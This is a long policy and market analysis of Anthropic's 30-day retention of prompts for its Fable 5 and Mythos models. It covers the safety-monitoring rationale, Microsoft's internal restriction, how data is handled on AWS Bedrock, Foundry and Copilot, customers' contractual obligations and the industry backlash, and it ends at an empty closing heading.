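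Longer storage also puts more customer data at risk. If a company's traffic is steady, a 30-day store holds a little over four times as much of its text as a 7-day store, and a thief could steal all of it or a court could order Anthropic to hand it over. Each added day probably helps less than the one before, because Anthropic will already have noticed many of the attacks. Anthropic has not shown at what point the extra detection stops being worth the extra exposure.

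The simplest explanation for the 30-day period is that Anthropic already used it for standard API customers, so its systems and contracts were set up for it. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), from the analyst firm Forrester, pointed out that the period also matched one in a White House executive order setting up a voluntary framework for sharing new models with the government before release. Forrester thought this brought safety monitoring closer to possible government visibility. It offered no evidence that the order had influenced the rule, and the framework concerns access to models before release, not customers' prompts.

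### Why Anthropic had to hold the data

OpenAI drew a different conclusion from the same premise. On 19 August it previewed a system in which automated checks compare related interactions while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives a limited signal about the type of activity, and its staff cannot read the text even when the checks flag something. The company was still testing the system with early customers, so the preview showed that a major supplier thought the approach workable but did not show that it caught as much misuse as Anthropic's approach.

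Two weeks later Anthropic announced its own version, which lets customers hold the monitoring data. With this it gave up the position that it had to store the data itself. In June, however, neither company had announced such a system, and storing the data itself may have been the only method Anthropic had ready.

Storing the data with Anthropic has some advantages. Anthropic's reviewers can read a flagged conversation and clear it if the classifier made a mistake, and the company still considered this useful in September. Anthropic can also connect requests made through different companies' accounts. If each company holds its own data, a pattern that spans several of them may be harder to see. Anthropic has not published how much detection, if any, it expects to lose this way.

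### Companies that Anthropic had already vetted

The argument is hardest to apply to the customers the rule affected. Anthropic had vetted them before granting ZDR, so it knew who they were. A bank or a software company with a signed contract is unlikely to be a front for an extortion gang. The threat reports describe no case in which a ZDR customer set out to misuse Claude.

The best answer to this objection is that API keys can be stolen. A thief using a bank's key looks like the bank, so vetting the bank does not help. Companies can log their own use of Claude to watch for theft, but those logs would miss a thief who uses the key from outside the company's systems. Anthropic sees the requests wherever they come from. That is a good reason for Anthropic to monitor vetted accounts, but it also applies to Opus 4.8, for which Anthropic continued to allow ZDR.

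Anthropic's later decisions also suggest that it saw room for exceptions. It described the rule as essential in mid-August, but about two weeks later it announced the temporary ZDR for eligible customers. For those customers it accepted, for at least a few months, the gap in detection that the rule was supposed to close. It may have judged that well-known companies posed little risk over a short period, or it may have been responding to commercial pressure.

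### Figures that Anthropic has not published

Anthropic's help pages, launch post, September announcement and threat reports contain no detection rate or false-positive rate for its analysis of stored data, and no comparison with shorter retention periods. Anthropic still gives the same reasons on its current help page, without figures. Forrester also mentioned no measurements in its summary of the technical white paper from the launch.

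The figures Anthropic did publish measure other things. At launch, it reported how often Fable's classifiers were triggered, but that figure covers requests as they arrive and counts correct detections and mistakes together. Anthropic also reported that it upheld about 1,700 (3%) of about 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025. The 3% figure is not an error rate for bans, since many users never appeal, and it has no particular connection with stored business data.

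The false-positive rate matters a lot when misuse is rare. Suppose 10,000 corporate workspaces use Fable and a thief has access to one. A monitoring system that wrongly flags 1% of innocent workspaces would probably catch the thief, but it would also flag about 100 innocent companies, whose text Anthropic could then keep for longer and might read. At a rate of 0.01%, it would flag about one innocent company. These numbers are invented, but customers had no real ones to judge how likely they were to be wrongly flagged.

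Anthropic could probably have compared different retention periods. It already had a set of known attacks and up to 30 days of data from customers on standard terms. It could have rerun its detection on only the last day, week or fortnight of that data and counted how many attacks it still found. It may have kept such results private because they would help attackers plan. That concern is reasonable for details of what its systems look for, but less so for the retention period, which Anthropic had already made public.

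## Microsoft: selling Fable 5 to customers while restricting its own staff

Microsoft sold access to Fable 5 through Microsoft Foundry, its cloud service for building software on AI models, and through Copilot, the programming assistant from its subsidiary GitHub. Microsoft's own employees also use Copilot, so the company, like other business customers, had to decide whether to let Anthropic store their prompts. The day after the launch, The Verge reported that Microsoft had not yet agreed to this.

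### The report of 10 June

*Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* (Warren, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Fable 5 was missing from the model menu in Microsoft's internal versions of GitHub Copilot. The other Claude models were still there because they ran under zero data retention (ZDR). Microsoft had told employees that its legal teams were evaluating Anthropic's new requirements, and it was unclear whether they would approve the model.

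Neither company confirmed the story. Microsoft did not reply to Warren before publication, and Babu, summarising the story for Reuters the same day, got no immediate reply from Microsoft or Anthropic. Ferra.ru's *Microsoft запретила сотрудникам использовать новейшую ИИ-модель Claude Fable* (2026), a short Russian summary, reported that Microsoft had declined to comment. Its only source was The Verge, so this was probably a misreading of Microsoft's failure to reply.

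Other outlets made stronger claims than Warren, who had described only a missing menu entry and an unfinished legal review. He did not report whether employees could still reach Fable another way, for example through Foundry. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* called the restriction a temporary ban. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* added that Microsoft had told staff to use the company's own alternatives, although models from other partners remained available. The coverage all seems to rely on the same unnamed sources, so the number of articles adds little evidence. But the account is plausible because it fits the terms on which GitHub was selling the model that week.

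### What Microsoft had to lose

According to Warren, Microsoft was mainly worried about customer data and confidential information. Warren gave no examples, but an engineer who asks a coding agent to find a bug may give it unreleased source code and error logs containing customer data. Microsoft holds much of its data on behalf of other companies, and its contracts with them may limit who else can store it. Its lawyers would then have to check those contracts even if Microsoft trusted Anthropic.

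Anthropic also competes with Microsoft. Claude Code does much the same job as GitHub Copilot, and Copilot's menu offers Microsoft's own coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, alongside Claude. Windows Central raised the concern that if Anthropic's safety systems flagged a Microsoft employee's conversation, Anthropic could keep it for up to two years, and people at a rival company might see Microsoft's data during an investigation.

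Anthropic's limits on training and staff access made this risk fairly narrow, since its product teams would not routinely see Microsoft's code. Microsoft may still have been more exposed than most customers. Its engineers fix vulnerabilities in Windows and build tools that detect attacks, and prompts about such work can look like the misuse that Anthropic's classifiers are meant to flag.

Microsoft employees could still send the same code to Opus 4.8, so the company was apparently willing to let an outside supplier process it. With Fable 5, Anthropic would also keep a copy. Rivalry alone therefore does not explain the restriction. Microsoft is also less likely to have been using the retention rule as an excuse to promote its own models, since it could then have removed the other Claude models too.

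### Selling a model that its own staff could not use

Microsoft's decisions to sell Fable 5 and to restrict its own employees' use of it concerned different data. When a retailer buys Fable through Microsoft, the retailer decides whether Anthropic may store its prompts, based on its own contracts and how sensitive its material is. Microsoft's lawyers were deciding only about Microsoft's data. They could have good reasons to refuse terms that many customers could safely accept, so selling the model to those customers was not necessarily hypocritical.

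GitHub kept Fable off by default in Copilot until an administrator enabled it, which left this choice to each business. A company whose lawyers were still reading the terms on 10 June would presumably have left it off. Its developers would then not have seen Fable in the menu, as was reportedly the case for Microsoft's employees.

Microsoft's advertising is harder to defend, because its Foundry sales post on launch day did not mention that Anthropic would store prompts and outputs. In the post, Microsoft described Anthropic's limits on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also recommended Fable for investment research, credit risk, contract review and legal due diligence, and told businesses that the model could reason over their organisation's data. GitHub explained the storage rule prominently to Copilot customers in its own announcement the same day, but customers who read only the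 Foundry post had to find it elsewhere. The rule could prevent a law firm or an investment bank from using the model at all.

On 29 June, while the US restriction still kept Fable offline, Microsoft made Claude in Foundry generally available. According to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026), Microsoft told customers they could use zero data retention (ZDR) for highly sensitive work. Microsoft's own staff were reportedly using the other Claude models under the same arrangement.

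### Buying Fable through Foundry

Microsoft warned in its documentation that Foundry customers who buy Claude agree to Anthropic's terms, and that Anthropic is the processor of the data. Microsoft provides the address where customers' software sends requests, and handles billing and usage records. Customers may assume that Microsoft handles their prompts, because they sign in with an Azure account and pay for Claude on their Azure bill.

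This division had confused customers even before Fable. In *Clarification Need*, posted on Microsoft's support forum in April, Meyer (2026) asked what Anthropic kept when a company used Claude through Foundry, and for how long. A Microsoft moderator replied that no single document fully described this, and that customers should not assume Anthropic kept nothing. The 30-day rule gave a definite answer, at least for Fable.

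Where the data is stored also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists two hosting options. Newer Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can run on Azure in a service that Anthropic operates, and Anthropic then stores any retained prompts and outputs there too. All Fable and Mythos models run only on Anthropic's own infrastructure. A company that chose Foundry to keep its text on Microsoft's cloud could therefore do so with Opus 4.8 but not with Fable.

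Fable customers on Foundry also have less control over where their data is processed, because they can use only the global deployment option. Customers who run Opus 4.8 on Azure can keep processing within the United States. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic's guidance on keeping data in a particular region covered Claude on Amazon's and Google's platforms but not on Foundry, which was a problem for European companies whichever Claude model they chose.

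A company with ZDR on Foundry needed a second Azure subscription for Fable, because Anthropic rules out ZDR in any subscription where Covered Models "can be accessed". Read literally, the rule would end ZDR for the company's Opus requests as soon as Fable became available in the same subscription, even if nobody used it.

To avoid this, the company sets up Fable in the second subscription, with its own address and login credentials. Software that uses both models then has to send each request to the right place. This takes some work, but it lets the company limit Fable to teams whose material it is willing to have stored. It still has to make sure that those teams do not use Fable with other material.

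### Using Fable in GitHub Copilot

GitHub had its own ZDR agreement with Anthropic, so Copilot customers did not have to arrange one for Claude themselves. The agreement covered Claude features in general release but not some that were still in testing. Many Copilot customers may never have known that they had ZDR, but they gave it up for any request they sent to Fable. The rule therefore affected more customers than just the companies that had negotiated ZDR with Anthropic. Programmers on GitHub's individual Pro+ and Max plans could pick Fable from the menu without an administrator's approval.

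Copilot had one clear advantage over Foundry. Storage depended on the model a developer chose, so a company could enable Fable and still have ZDR for its Opus requests without creating a separate account. But if a developer switches from Opus to Fable during a task, Copilot presumably has to pass along the earlier conversation so that Fable can continue the work. Anthropic would then store text originally sent to Opus.

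GitHub also became less specific about the retention period. At launch it told customers that Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days. Its July documentation gave no period and referred readers to Section F of Anthropic's terms, which does not state one either. Its September announcement of Fable 5.1 also omitted the period and linked to Anthropic's help page. There is no sign that Anthropic began keeping ordinary Copilot traffic for longer, but administrators now had to get the period from Anthropic.

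In that announcement, GitHub (2026) also offered eligible businesses a temporary exemption that let them use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR until the end of the year, while Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). A company had to apply through its GitHub account team because ordinary support staff could not approve the exemption. GitHub would then route the company's Fable requests to a version of the service that stored nothing. An administrator still had to enable each model.

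According to GitHub's September documentation, customers who used Fable with ZDR agreed to use it only for internal operations. They could develop and test products for their own customers, but could not make the model or its outputs available outside the company. This permission and this ban are hard to reconcile, because code that Fable writes for a product is an output, and the product's buyers may receive it. GitHub probably meant to stop companies from offering Fable to the public, for example through a chatbot, because neither GitHub nor Anthropic would have vetted those users. A company that planned to ship Fable's code would still have been wise to ask whether the terms allowed it.

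### After the legal review

Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic appears to have published the result of the review or said whether Microsoft's employees later got Fable. Two days after Warren's report, the US government's order took the model away from everyone, so the lawyers' decision made no practical difference for almost three weeks. On 1 July, GitHub (2026) announced on X that Fable was available in Copilot again. The announcement was for GitHub's customers, and Microsoft could still have kept the model out of its internal menu.

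The September exemption might have solved Microsoft's problem. If Anthropic kept no copy of ordinary requests, most of the reported concern about confidential data would disappear. Employees writing software would also seem to meet the exemption's condition on internal use. But it is not known whether Microsoft applied or qualified for it.

It is also unclear how much Microsoft's restriction influenced Anthropic. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* named Microsoft as an example of a company that had reacted to the rule. Microsoft was well known and also sold the model, so it probably drew more attention to the objections than most customers could have. But Anthropic said it had developed EFS, the replacement for the rule, with more than 100 customers and its cloud partners, including Microsoft's Azure.

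Foundry customers were still waiting for that replacement in late November. Anthropic had promised in September that EFS would work on Foundry, but support was still to come when the public beta opened. In early December, Anthropic's tables of the features available under EFS covered only its direct API.

Companies that use Fable with ZDR through Copilot have a firmer deadline. Anthropic offered its own temporary ZDR until EFS was ready, but GitHub's exemption expires at the end of December, after which GitHub requires EFS. Copilot was not among the products for which Anthropic promised EFS support in September. If EFS does not work in Copilot by January, these companies will need an extension or have to choose between 30-day storage and another model.

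## Amazon Bedrock: whether data leaves the customer's cloud

Anthropic is the data processor for Foundry customers, even though Microsoft bills them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, offers models from many developers through Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock customers expected a different arrangement, because until June 2026 AWS told them that those developers never received their text.

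AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said in April that Bedrock did not store prompts or outputs or share them with model developers, and that no person reviewed them. Automated classifiers checked for abuse, and AWS might give model developers anonymised statistics from those checks.

Many companies already kept their files and databases with Amazon. Their lawyers had approved the contract and their security staff had examined the supplier, so they could use Claude through Bedrock without taking on a new supplier. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that the promise about data got Bedrock through procurement and legal review. Price was not a reason to choose Bedrock, since Claude cost exactly the same from Anthropic directly, according to one commenter in the Hacker News discussion *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic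 for Mythos*. Another said that their large organisation would have picked a different model without the promise about data.

### What Amazon and Anthropic said in June

Near the end of its 9 June post announcing Fable 5, AWS warned that once a customer opted in to retention, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". AWS edited the post that day and the next to correct its sample code and add instructions but did not change this sentence, so it was probably not a mistake.

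AWS's other documents were consistent with the post. The mid-June version of *Data retention*, AWS's technical guide to the setting, stated that Fable prompts and outputs were "shared with Anthropic" and kept for up to 30 days. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded a new clause in the AWS Service Terms dated 9 June. Under the clause, a customer who opted in instructed AWS to transfer its content and the associated metadata to Anthropic, which would process them under Anthropic's own data processing addendum.

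On its help page, however, Anthropic wrote that for Bedrock customers "retained data stays in AWS".

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, pointed out the contradiction on 10 June and suggested that both companies could be right if the text stays in storage inside AWS and Anthropic's classifiers and approved reviewers read it there. Section F of Anthropic's terms, under which Anthropic processes Covered Model data from Bedrock, is consistent with this explanation. AWS's wording fits it less well, because "transfer" and "leave" describe data that moves.

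### What changed in September

AWS replaced the arrangement on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. Under a new setting called `aws_review`, AWS keeps prompts and outputs inside its own boundary for up to 30 days, and Amazon's staff do the human review that Anthropic requires. ConductAtlas recorded that the terms dated 1 September no longer contained the transfer clause, which was still in the 20 August version.

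The current version of AWS's *Data retention* applies the new arrangement to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. AWS keeps and reviews the copy, and Anthropic does not receive it. Amazon's and Anthropic's documents now agree on this point.

AWS and Anthropic have not published enough to establish whether AWS sent customer text to Anthropic before September. AWS writes that it does not share content with model developers "today" and that sharing is "not supported", which could mean that it shut down a working connection to Anthropic or that it never built one. Customers could use Fable on Bedrock for three days in June and again from 1 July, so the transfer clause covered about nine weeks of use. A company that used the model in those weeks had authorised AWS to send its text to Anthropic, and it cannot safely tell its own clients that nothing was sent unless AWS confirms this in writing.

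AWS is also not quite consistent about which requests its staff may read. The November version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows human review only of traffic that a classifier has flagged, while the AWS data retention guide allows review of any Fable request. The narrower rule is probably closer to practice, since nobody could read all the traffic, but a careful lawyer would plan for the broader one.

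Under the Service Terms of 15 June, recorded by ConductAtlas, AWS may still tell a model's developer about a customer's use of the model, as long as it leaves out the customer's content. For example, AWS may tell Anthropic which requests carry the markers that Claude Code adds.

### Turning the setting on

Bedrock blocks Fable until the customer changes a setting. At launch the process went as follows:

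1. An administrator sends AWS a command that sets the retention mode to `provider_data_share`, either for the account or for one project within it. AWS offered no button for this in its web console.
2. When a request for Fable arrives, Bedrock looks up the project's mode. If the project has none of its own, Bedrock uses the account's mode, and failing that the model's default.
3. Bedrock compares this mode with those the model accepts. Fable accepted only `provider_data_share`, so Bedrock refused requests under any other mode, including zero retention.
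4. If the mode matches, Fable answers and the 30-day retention period starts.

The steps are the same today with `aws_review`. Customers who chose the old mode don't have to change it, because AWS treats it as a broader permission that includes the new one.

The setting permits retention, but whether data is actually stored depends on the model. On Bedrock, unlike on Anthropic's own platform, a company can call Opus 4.8 and Fable from the same project and have only the Fable requests stored. AWS was less clear about this in June. It gave Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose data AWS itself retained, but also wrote that nothing had changed for older models.

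The choice between account and project also depends on how the customer's software connects to Bedrock, because projects exist only on a newer connection point called Mantle. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reported that on 1 July Fable worked through the older connection but not through Mantle in any of the five regions tried. A customer with the same problem would have had to turn the setting on for the whole account, allowing anyone in the account with permission to use Fable to send it data.

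Classmethod, a Japanese reseller of Claude, also had a request from Tokyo refused because the retention mode there was still "default". It could not identify why the mode hadn't changed, but the probable reason is that the setting applies only to the region where the customer makes it, as AWS's current guide explains. AWS can also process a request in a different region from the one where it was sent, and it then stores the copy in the region that processed it. AWS launched Fable 5.1 with US and global routing, so a European company that needs its data stored in Europe has to check the route as well as the retention mode.

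Farris objected mainly to the way AWS introduced the setting. It went live with the model, so an employee with the right key could change a whole account's data policy before the security team knew that was possible. AWS also logged changes made through Mantle under a different name from ordinary Bedrock events, so a company's existing alarms might miss them. Farris recommended an organisation-wide rule that blocks every mode except zero retention, with exemptions only for approved accounts. AWS documented such a rule, but according to Farris it did so only after the launch.

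Under the mid-June guide, a company that needed zero retention could ask its AWS account manager for an exception, and AWS would decide together with the model's developer. It is not known whether anyone obtained one for Fable before September. Since then, AWS has offered zero retention until 31 December to customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

### Google Cloud and Claude Platform on AWS

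Amazon also offers Claude Platform on AWS, which is easy to confuse with Bedrock. It is Anthropic's own platform, and Anthropic handles the retained data there. Customers turn on retention for each workspace, as they do when they buy from Anthropic directly. When Fable 5 launched, Amazon recommended Claude Platform on AWS for customers who did not need to keep their data in a particular region, and Bedrock for those who did.

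A company whose rules allow "Claude on AWS" without naming the specific product could therefore end up with its prompts at Anthropic. The September change did not affect this risk, because AWS's own reviewers work only on Bedrock traffic.

Anthropic uses the same wording for Google Cloud's Agent Platform as for Bedrock, with the retained data staying in Google's cloud. This wording specifies where the copy is stored but not who can read it. Section F also covers Google's platform, so Farris's suggestion that Anthropic might read the text in place applies there too. A Google customer who has promised that Anthropic will not see any text should ask Google who carries out the review.

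### A software firm that lists only Amazon

A firm that sells help-desk software to European retailers might send shoppers' complaints to Claude on Bedrock to draft replies. The complaints would contain names, addresses and order histories. In its contracts, the firm would list Amazon as the only other company that processes this data. Lawyers would call Amazon a sub-processor, because the firm itself processes the data on the retailers' behalf.

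In July the firm wants to move from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. Under the AWS terms then in force, it would be instructing AWS to send the messages to Anthropic, which would become another sub-processor. European data protection law requires the retailers to authorise this. If a contract lets the firm add sub-processors after giving notice, the firm must notify the retailer and allow time for objections. If the contract permits only Amazon, the firm needs a signed amendment. If one retailer refuses, the firm can keep that retailer's messages on Opus, as long as its software can separate them.

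Farris's list also includes internal work, such as updating the published list of sub-processors and the records of processing, and checking the legal basis for each use of the model. The firm would presumably also have to review Anthropic's security and correct any questionnaire in which it told a retailer that no model developer receives the retailer's data. If an engineer had already tried Fable on real messages in June, the firm would need to find those requests in its logs and ask its lawyers whether it had broken a contract.

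The agreement with Anthropic would take less work. Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock, and customers accept its terms, which AWS publishes in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. A version dated August 2025 already barred Anthropic from training on customer content, treated that content as confidential and applied Anthropic's data processing addendum. Before Fable, these clauses had little practical effect because Anthropic did not receive the content.

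Farris also worried about the CLOUD Act, an American law that lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when they store it abroad. Amazon is also an American company, so the law already covered the firm's data, though under ZDR there was normally no stored prompt to demand. Creating a stored copy is a bigger change than adding Anthropic as a second company the authorities can ask.

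Even with the text stored inside AWS, the firm would have to list Anthropic if Anthropic's reviewers could read it there, because reading personal data also counts as processing it.

If the firm waits until September, it does not need the retailers to accept another company, because Amazon, which they have already accepted, keeps the copy and does the reviewing. But AWS now stores the shoppers' messages for up to 30 days and its employees may read some of them, neither of which happened with Opus. A firm that promised nobody would store or read the messages still has to amend that promise, and one that promised to erase a shopper's data within a week may be unable to do so.

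It should also look for accounts that still use `provider_data_share`. AWS does not currently use that permission, but there is no reason to keep it when `aws_review` gives the same access to Fable.

### Objections from developers

Many early objections came from people in roughly this firm's position. One commenter on Hacker News argued that limits on data sharing in customer contracts were the main reason to use Bedrock, so the rule made Fable unusable for the customers who gained most from the service. Farris wrote that without its neutrality Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". A German developer quoted by InfoQ called the change a deal breaker and expected many European companies to agree.

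Others thought the problem was exaggerated. One asked whether Amazon's contracts ruled out every third party, since its support and data-centre staff might include contractors. Another said a company could put Anthropic through the usual compliance checks and approve it as a sub-processor for its most sensitive data. That is realistic for a large company deciding about its own data, but harder for a supplier with several hundred customers, any of whom may object.

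Some developers feared that Anthropic would train on their documents despite its promise not to. One reply was that they had already trusted Anthropic's promise not to store their prompts, so they had no reason to think it was lying now. This is a good argument for customers who bought directly from Anthropic, because they had to take its word for both promises and had little way to check either.

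The argument is less convincing for Bedrock customers, who had relied on AWS not to pass their text on and so had depended much less on Anthropic's honesty. Under the June terms, they had to trust a second company, which some had chosen Bedrock to avoid. The developer who made the argument also accepted that the promise not to train on the data did not protect a stored copy against leaks, theft or coercion.

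## Software companies and the Wall Street Journal's July report

Many of the developers who complained about Bedrock had made promises to clients that the 30-day rule would have broken. Naveen Rao, founder of the computer-hardware start-up Unconventional AI, objected instead to a supplier keeping a copy of his own company's secrets. In June he called the policy a "red line" because the company's prompts contained its design files and documents.

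Rao had sold the chip designer Nervana to Intel and the model-training company MosaicML to Databricks. Databricks' security chief had publicly supported the rule at launch, so Rao was disagreeing with a former employer. The two companies also faced different risks. An unfinished design may be most of what a young hardware company owns, and a leak could erase its lead over larger competitors. Taken literally, a red line means not using Fable while the rule stands.

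Gergely Orosz, a former Uber engineering manager who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter popular with software developers, objected that there was no opt-out. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) had to opt in, but a company could avoid the storage only by not using the model. Orosz probably wasn't a large customer himself, but many of his readers help choose the tools their employers buy.

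### What the Journal reported

In late July the Wall Street Journal reported that start-up founders, software executives and AI researchers were turning against Anthropic. Mint also carried the article, and Hindustan Times ran it in India as *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* (2026). The summary under the Hindustan Times headline attributes the distrust to competitive tactics, guardrails and Anthropic's lack of support for open-weight models, and does not mention data retention.

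The article covers retention only briefly. A long Chinese version from the news site Ifeng, 凤凰网科技's *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮* (2026), gives it half a sentence near the top and three short paragraphs at the end, about a tenth of the text. The proportion in the English original may differ a little. The half-sentence lists the change in retention policy among the things that had brought Anthropic criticism.

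In its closing paragraphs, the Journal reported that Fable 5 did not support zero data retention (ZDR) and that Anthropic kept users' data for 30 days for what it called trust and safety purposes. This displeased some companies, especially those in industries that handle sensitive data. Some also feared that Anthropic would train new models on their data, which would help it launch more products that competed with theirs.

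An Anthropic spokesperson replied that employees could not view the retained conversations and that the company had promised not to train new models on them. The spokesperson added that the restrictions applied only to Fable and Mythos, the company's most capable models.

The first part of this reply goes further than Anthropic's help page, under which staff in July could not read conversations by default but could gain access through a controlled route. The spokesperson may have been describing the default, or the exception may have been left out of the reporting. The help page is the better guide for a customer deciding whether to send design files to Fable.

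The Journal reported objections to the 30-day rule but named no company or person who had made them. It also did not report how many companies had objected or whether any had stopped using Fable.

The people the Journal named were discussing issues other than data retention. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, and Notion's head of AI, Sarah Sachs, were reacting to Claude Design, a tool Anthropic launched in April that some people saw as a direct competitor to Figma, an Anthropic partner. Other people it named criticised Fable 5's limits on AI research questions or Anthropic's warnings about open-weight models.

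Anthropic responded in general terms that its measures were necessary to keep the models safe and to stop adversaries from using them to create serious risks. Kevin Bryan, an associate professor at the University of Toronto who studies innovation, was the only outsider in the article to defend the company. He argued that worries about releasing the most capable models openly were real and widely shared, because users would immediately break the safeguards and nobody could then recall the model. His argument supported Anthropic's position on open weights, but nobody outside the company defended the 30-day rule in the article.

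Some founders told the Journal that Claude Design made them look seriously at cheaper open-weight models. Anthropic launched Claude Design about two months before it introduced the 30-day rule, so the rule may have added to these founders' distrust but cannot have started it. In June, the hidden limits on AI research came out at the same time as the rule, and the Journal treated both as reasons for the growing distrust.

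Other coverage that week does not help separate the causes. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described a "new bad blood" in Silicon Valley, in which a company's style and posture mattered as much as its policies. A founder who already disliked Anthropic's manner would probably have read a new storage rule less charitably. The ill feeling had not visibly damaged the business by then. Constantin's *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (2026) noted that Anthropic was still the world's most valuable start-up.

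### How other outlets retold the story

The retention complaint became more prominent as other outlets summarised the article. *“不作死就不会死”，硅谷开始反Anthropic，Claude产品被强令封杀*, by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, listed stricter data retention in its opening summary as one of three targets of the backlash. It described "many" corporate customers as uneasy, while 凤凰网科技 reported that "some" companies had expressed dissatisfaction.

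The strongest claim came from the trade site Techstrong.ai, which said in *Silicon Valley Turns on Anthropic as Safety Rhetoric Clashes With Commercial Ambition* that the 30-day rule and the hidden limits together led many start-ups to conclude that relying on Anthropic threatened their existence. The site had collected comments from several executives by email, but none of those it published was about retention. Tim Leehealey of Strike48, for example, complained that price increases on older models had cost the company $30,000 a day for a time.

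By contrast, Drecksler (2026) covered the rule in one sentence near the end of *Anthropic faces a Silicon Valley backlash*, a short summary for online retailers. This is closer to the rule's place in the original.

The Wallstreetcn article also repeated a Reddit post about an unnamed company that had told its staff to stop using all Anthropic products by 31 August, supposedly on US government orders. The post is weak evidence, and the instructions it reproduced warned employees about losing contracts, not data storage. Constantin noted that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, which would be a more likely explanation if the post was genuine.

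### Whether a supplier could learn from its customers' prompts

The fear that the Journal described in one sentence connects the storage rule with Claude Design. A software company that develops a product with Claude sends Anthropic its code and often its plans. Anthropic now keeps this material for 30 days, and it also launches its own products. The software company may therefore be paying and helping a future competitor.

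Ashish Nagar, chief executive of LevelAI, told Techstrong.ai that the backlash was really about the industry realising that model providers are "competitors, not utilities". Nagar was not talking about retention, but his remark explains why the rule made software companies so uneasy. A company that expects its model provider to compete with it will want to know what the provider can see.

A company that makes design software might use Fable to build an unannounced feature. Anthropic could benefit most directly by training a later model on the company's code and discussions, to make it better at building such features for everyone. Anthropic's contract forbids this unless the customer agrees, but once the text is stored, the customer has only that promise to rely on.

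Anthropic's product staff could also read the prompts and copy the idea. This would break Anthropic's launch promise to use the data only for safety, and its access rules are meant to keep such staff out. An approved reviewer might still see the idea if a classifier flagged the conversation, and would remember it even though Anthropic could punish them for passing it on.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reported in September that both Anthropic and OpenAI collect metadata about how corporate customers use their products, and that its exact contents are hard to establish. Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises this information, and the companies do not use it to train models.

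Even aggregated figures could be commercially useful. If they showed that a growing share of customers used Claude to produce slides or page layouts, Anthropic would have a reason to build a tool for that, even if it read no prompts and had no 30-day store. ZDR covers only prompts and outputs, so a company worried mainly that Anthropic will spot a profitable market has reason to ask about metadata as well as retention.

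Claude Design is not evidence that the fear has come true. Anthropic launched it in April, so prompts stored under the June rule cannot have contributed to it. The launch date does not rule out the use of older prompts, because Anthropic was already keeping those of its standard API customers for up to 30 days. But a simpler explanation is that Figma's product is on public sale, so any competitor can study it.

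The Journal reported that companies were afraid Anthropic would use their retained prompts to train a model or design a product. It did not report that this had happened to any of them, and no one appears to have published evidence that it has. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because customers cannot inspect Anthropic's training data. But secret use on any scale would need the cooperation of a number of employees, any of whom could report it, and would expose Anthropic to lawsuits from the large companies it most wants as customers.

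Customers could also reasonably ask whether the promise on training would last, since some had built their systems around ZDR and then found that Anthropic would not offer it on its best model. Software suppliers do change such terms. PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* describes how HubSpot, which sells marketing software, published new data terms on 1 July and withdrew them within four days, after customers questioned how one of its features related to a setting for AI training.

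The comparison with ZDR is not entirely fair to Anthropic, because the company asked for consent before it stored anything. If it handled a change to the training terms the same way, customers could at least refuse, though they might again have to give up the newest model.

### Nadella's warning

On 12 July, about two weeks before the Journal's article, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, set out a theory of this fear in an essay on X called "The Reverse Information Paradox". It builds on a 1962 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow about the difficulty of selling information. A buyer cannot judge what information is worth without seeing it, but after seeing it has no reason to pay for it. Nadella argued that with AI the buyer gives information away, because a company has to pay for a model and also share its own knowledge with it to get good work out of it.

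Nadella was more concerned about what the essay calls "exhaust" than about confidential files. The term covers the prompts people write, the tools their agents use and, above all, the corrections they make when a model gets something wrong. An insurer's staff might correct Claude's draft decisions on claims a hundred times a week. Each correction would have little value alone, but a year of them would show how the insurer's experienced staff judge claims, which the company may never have written down. A supplier that learned from those corrections could offer the same judgement to every other insurer.

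The argument is weakest in assuming that correcting a model teaches it. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* summarised the essay with the claim that every fix teaches the model, but a user's correction does not change the model's parameters. It influences later answers only because the software resends it with the rest of the conversation. The correction can reach other customers only if the supplier keeps the text and trains a later model on it. If Anthropic keeps its promise, it will not train models on the insurer's corrections.

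Nadella objected to suppliers that reserve the right to learn from customers' usage, and his argument holds for those suppliers. But PPC Land noted that his essay cites no research measuring how much knowledge companies lose this way and does not estimate what that knowledge is worth. The essay describes well what a supplier could gain by training on business conversations, but it is not evidence that Anthropic was doing so.

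Nadella also wrote that AI companies claim the right to train on public data but restrict what customers may do with the outputs, including training their own models. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a commentary by a former member of Google's AI research team, made a related objection to Fable 5's limits on AI research. It compared them to a hypothetical Microsoft ban on using its tools to write competing software. A company can find such terms one-sided even if it believes Anthropic's promises about its data.

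### The executives' commercial interests

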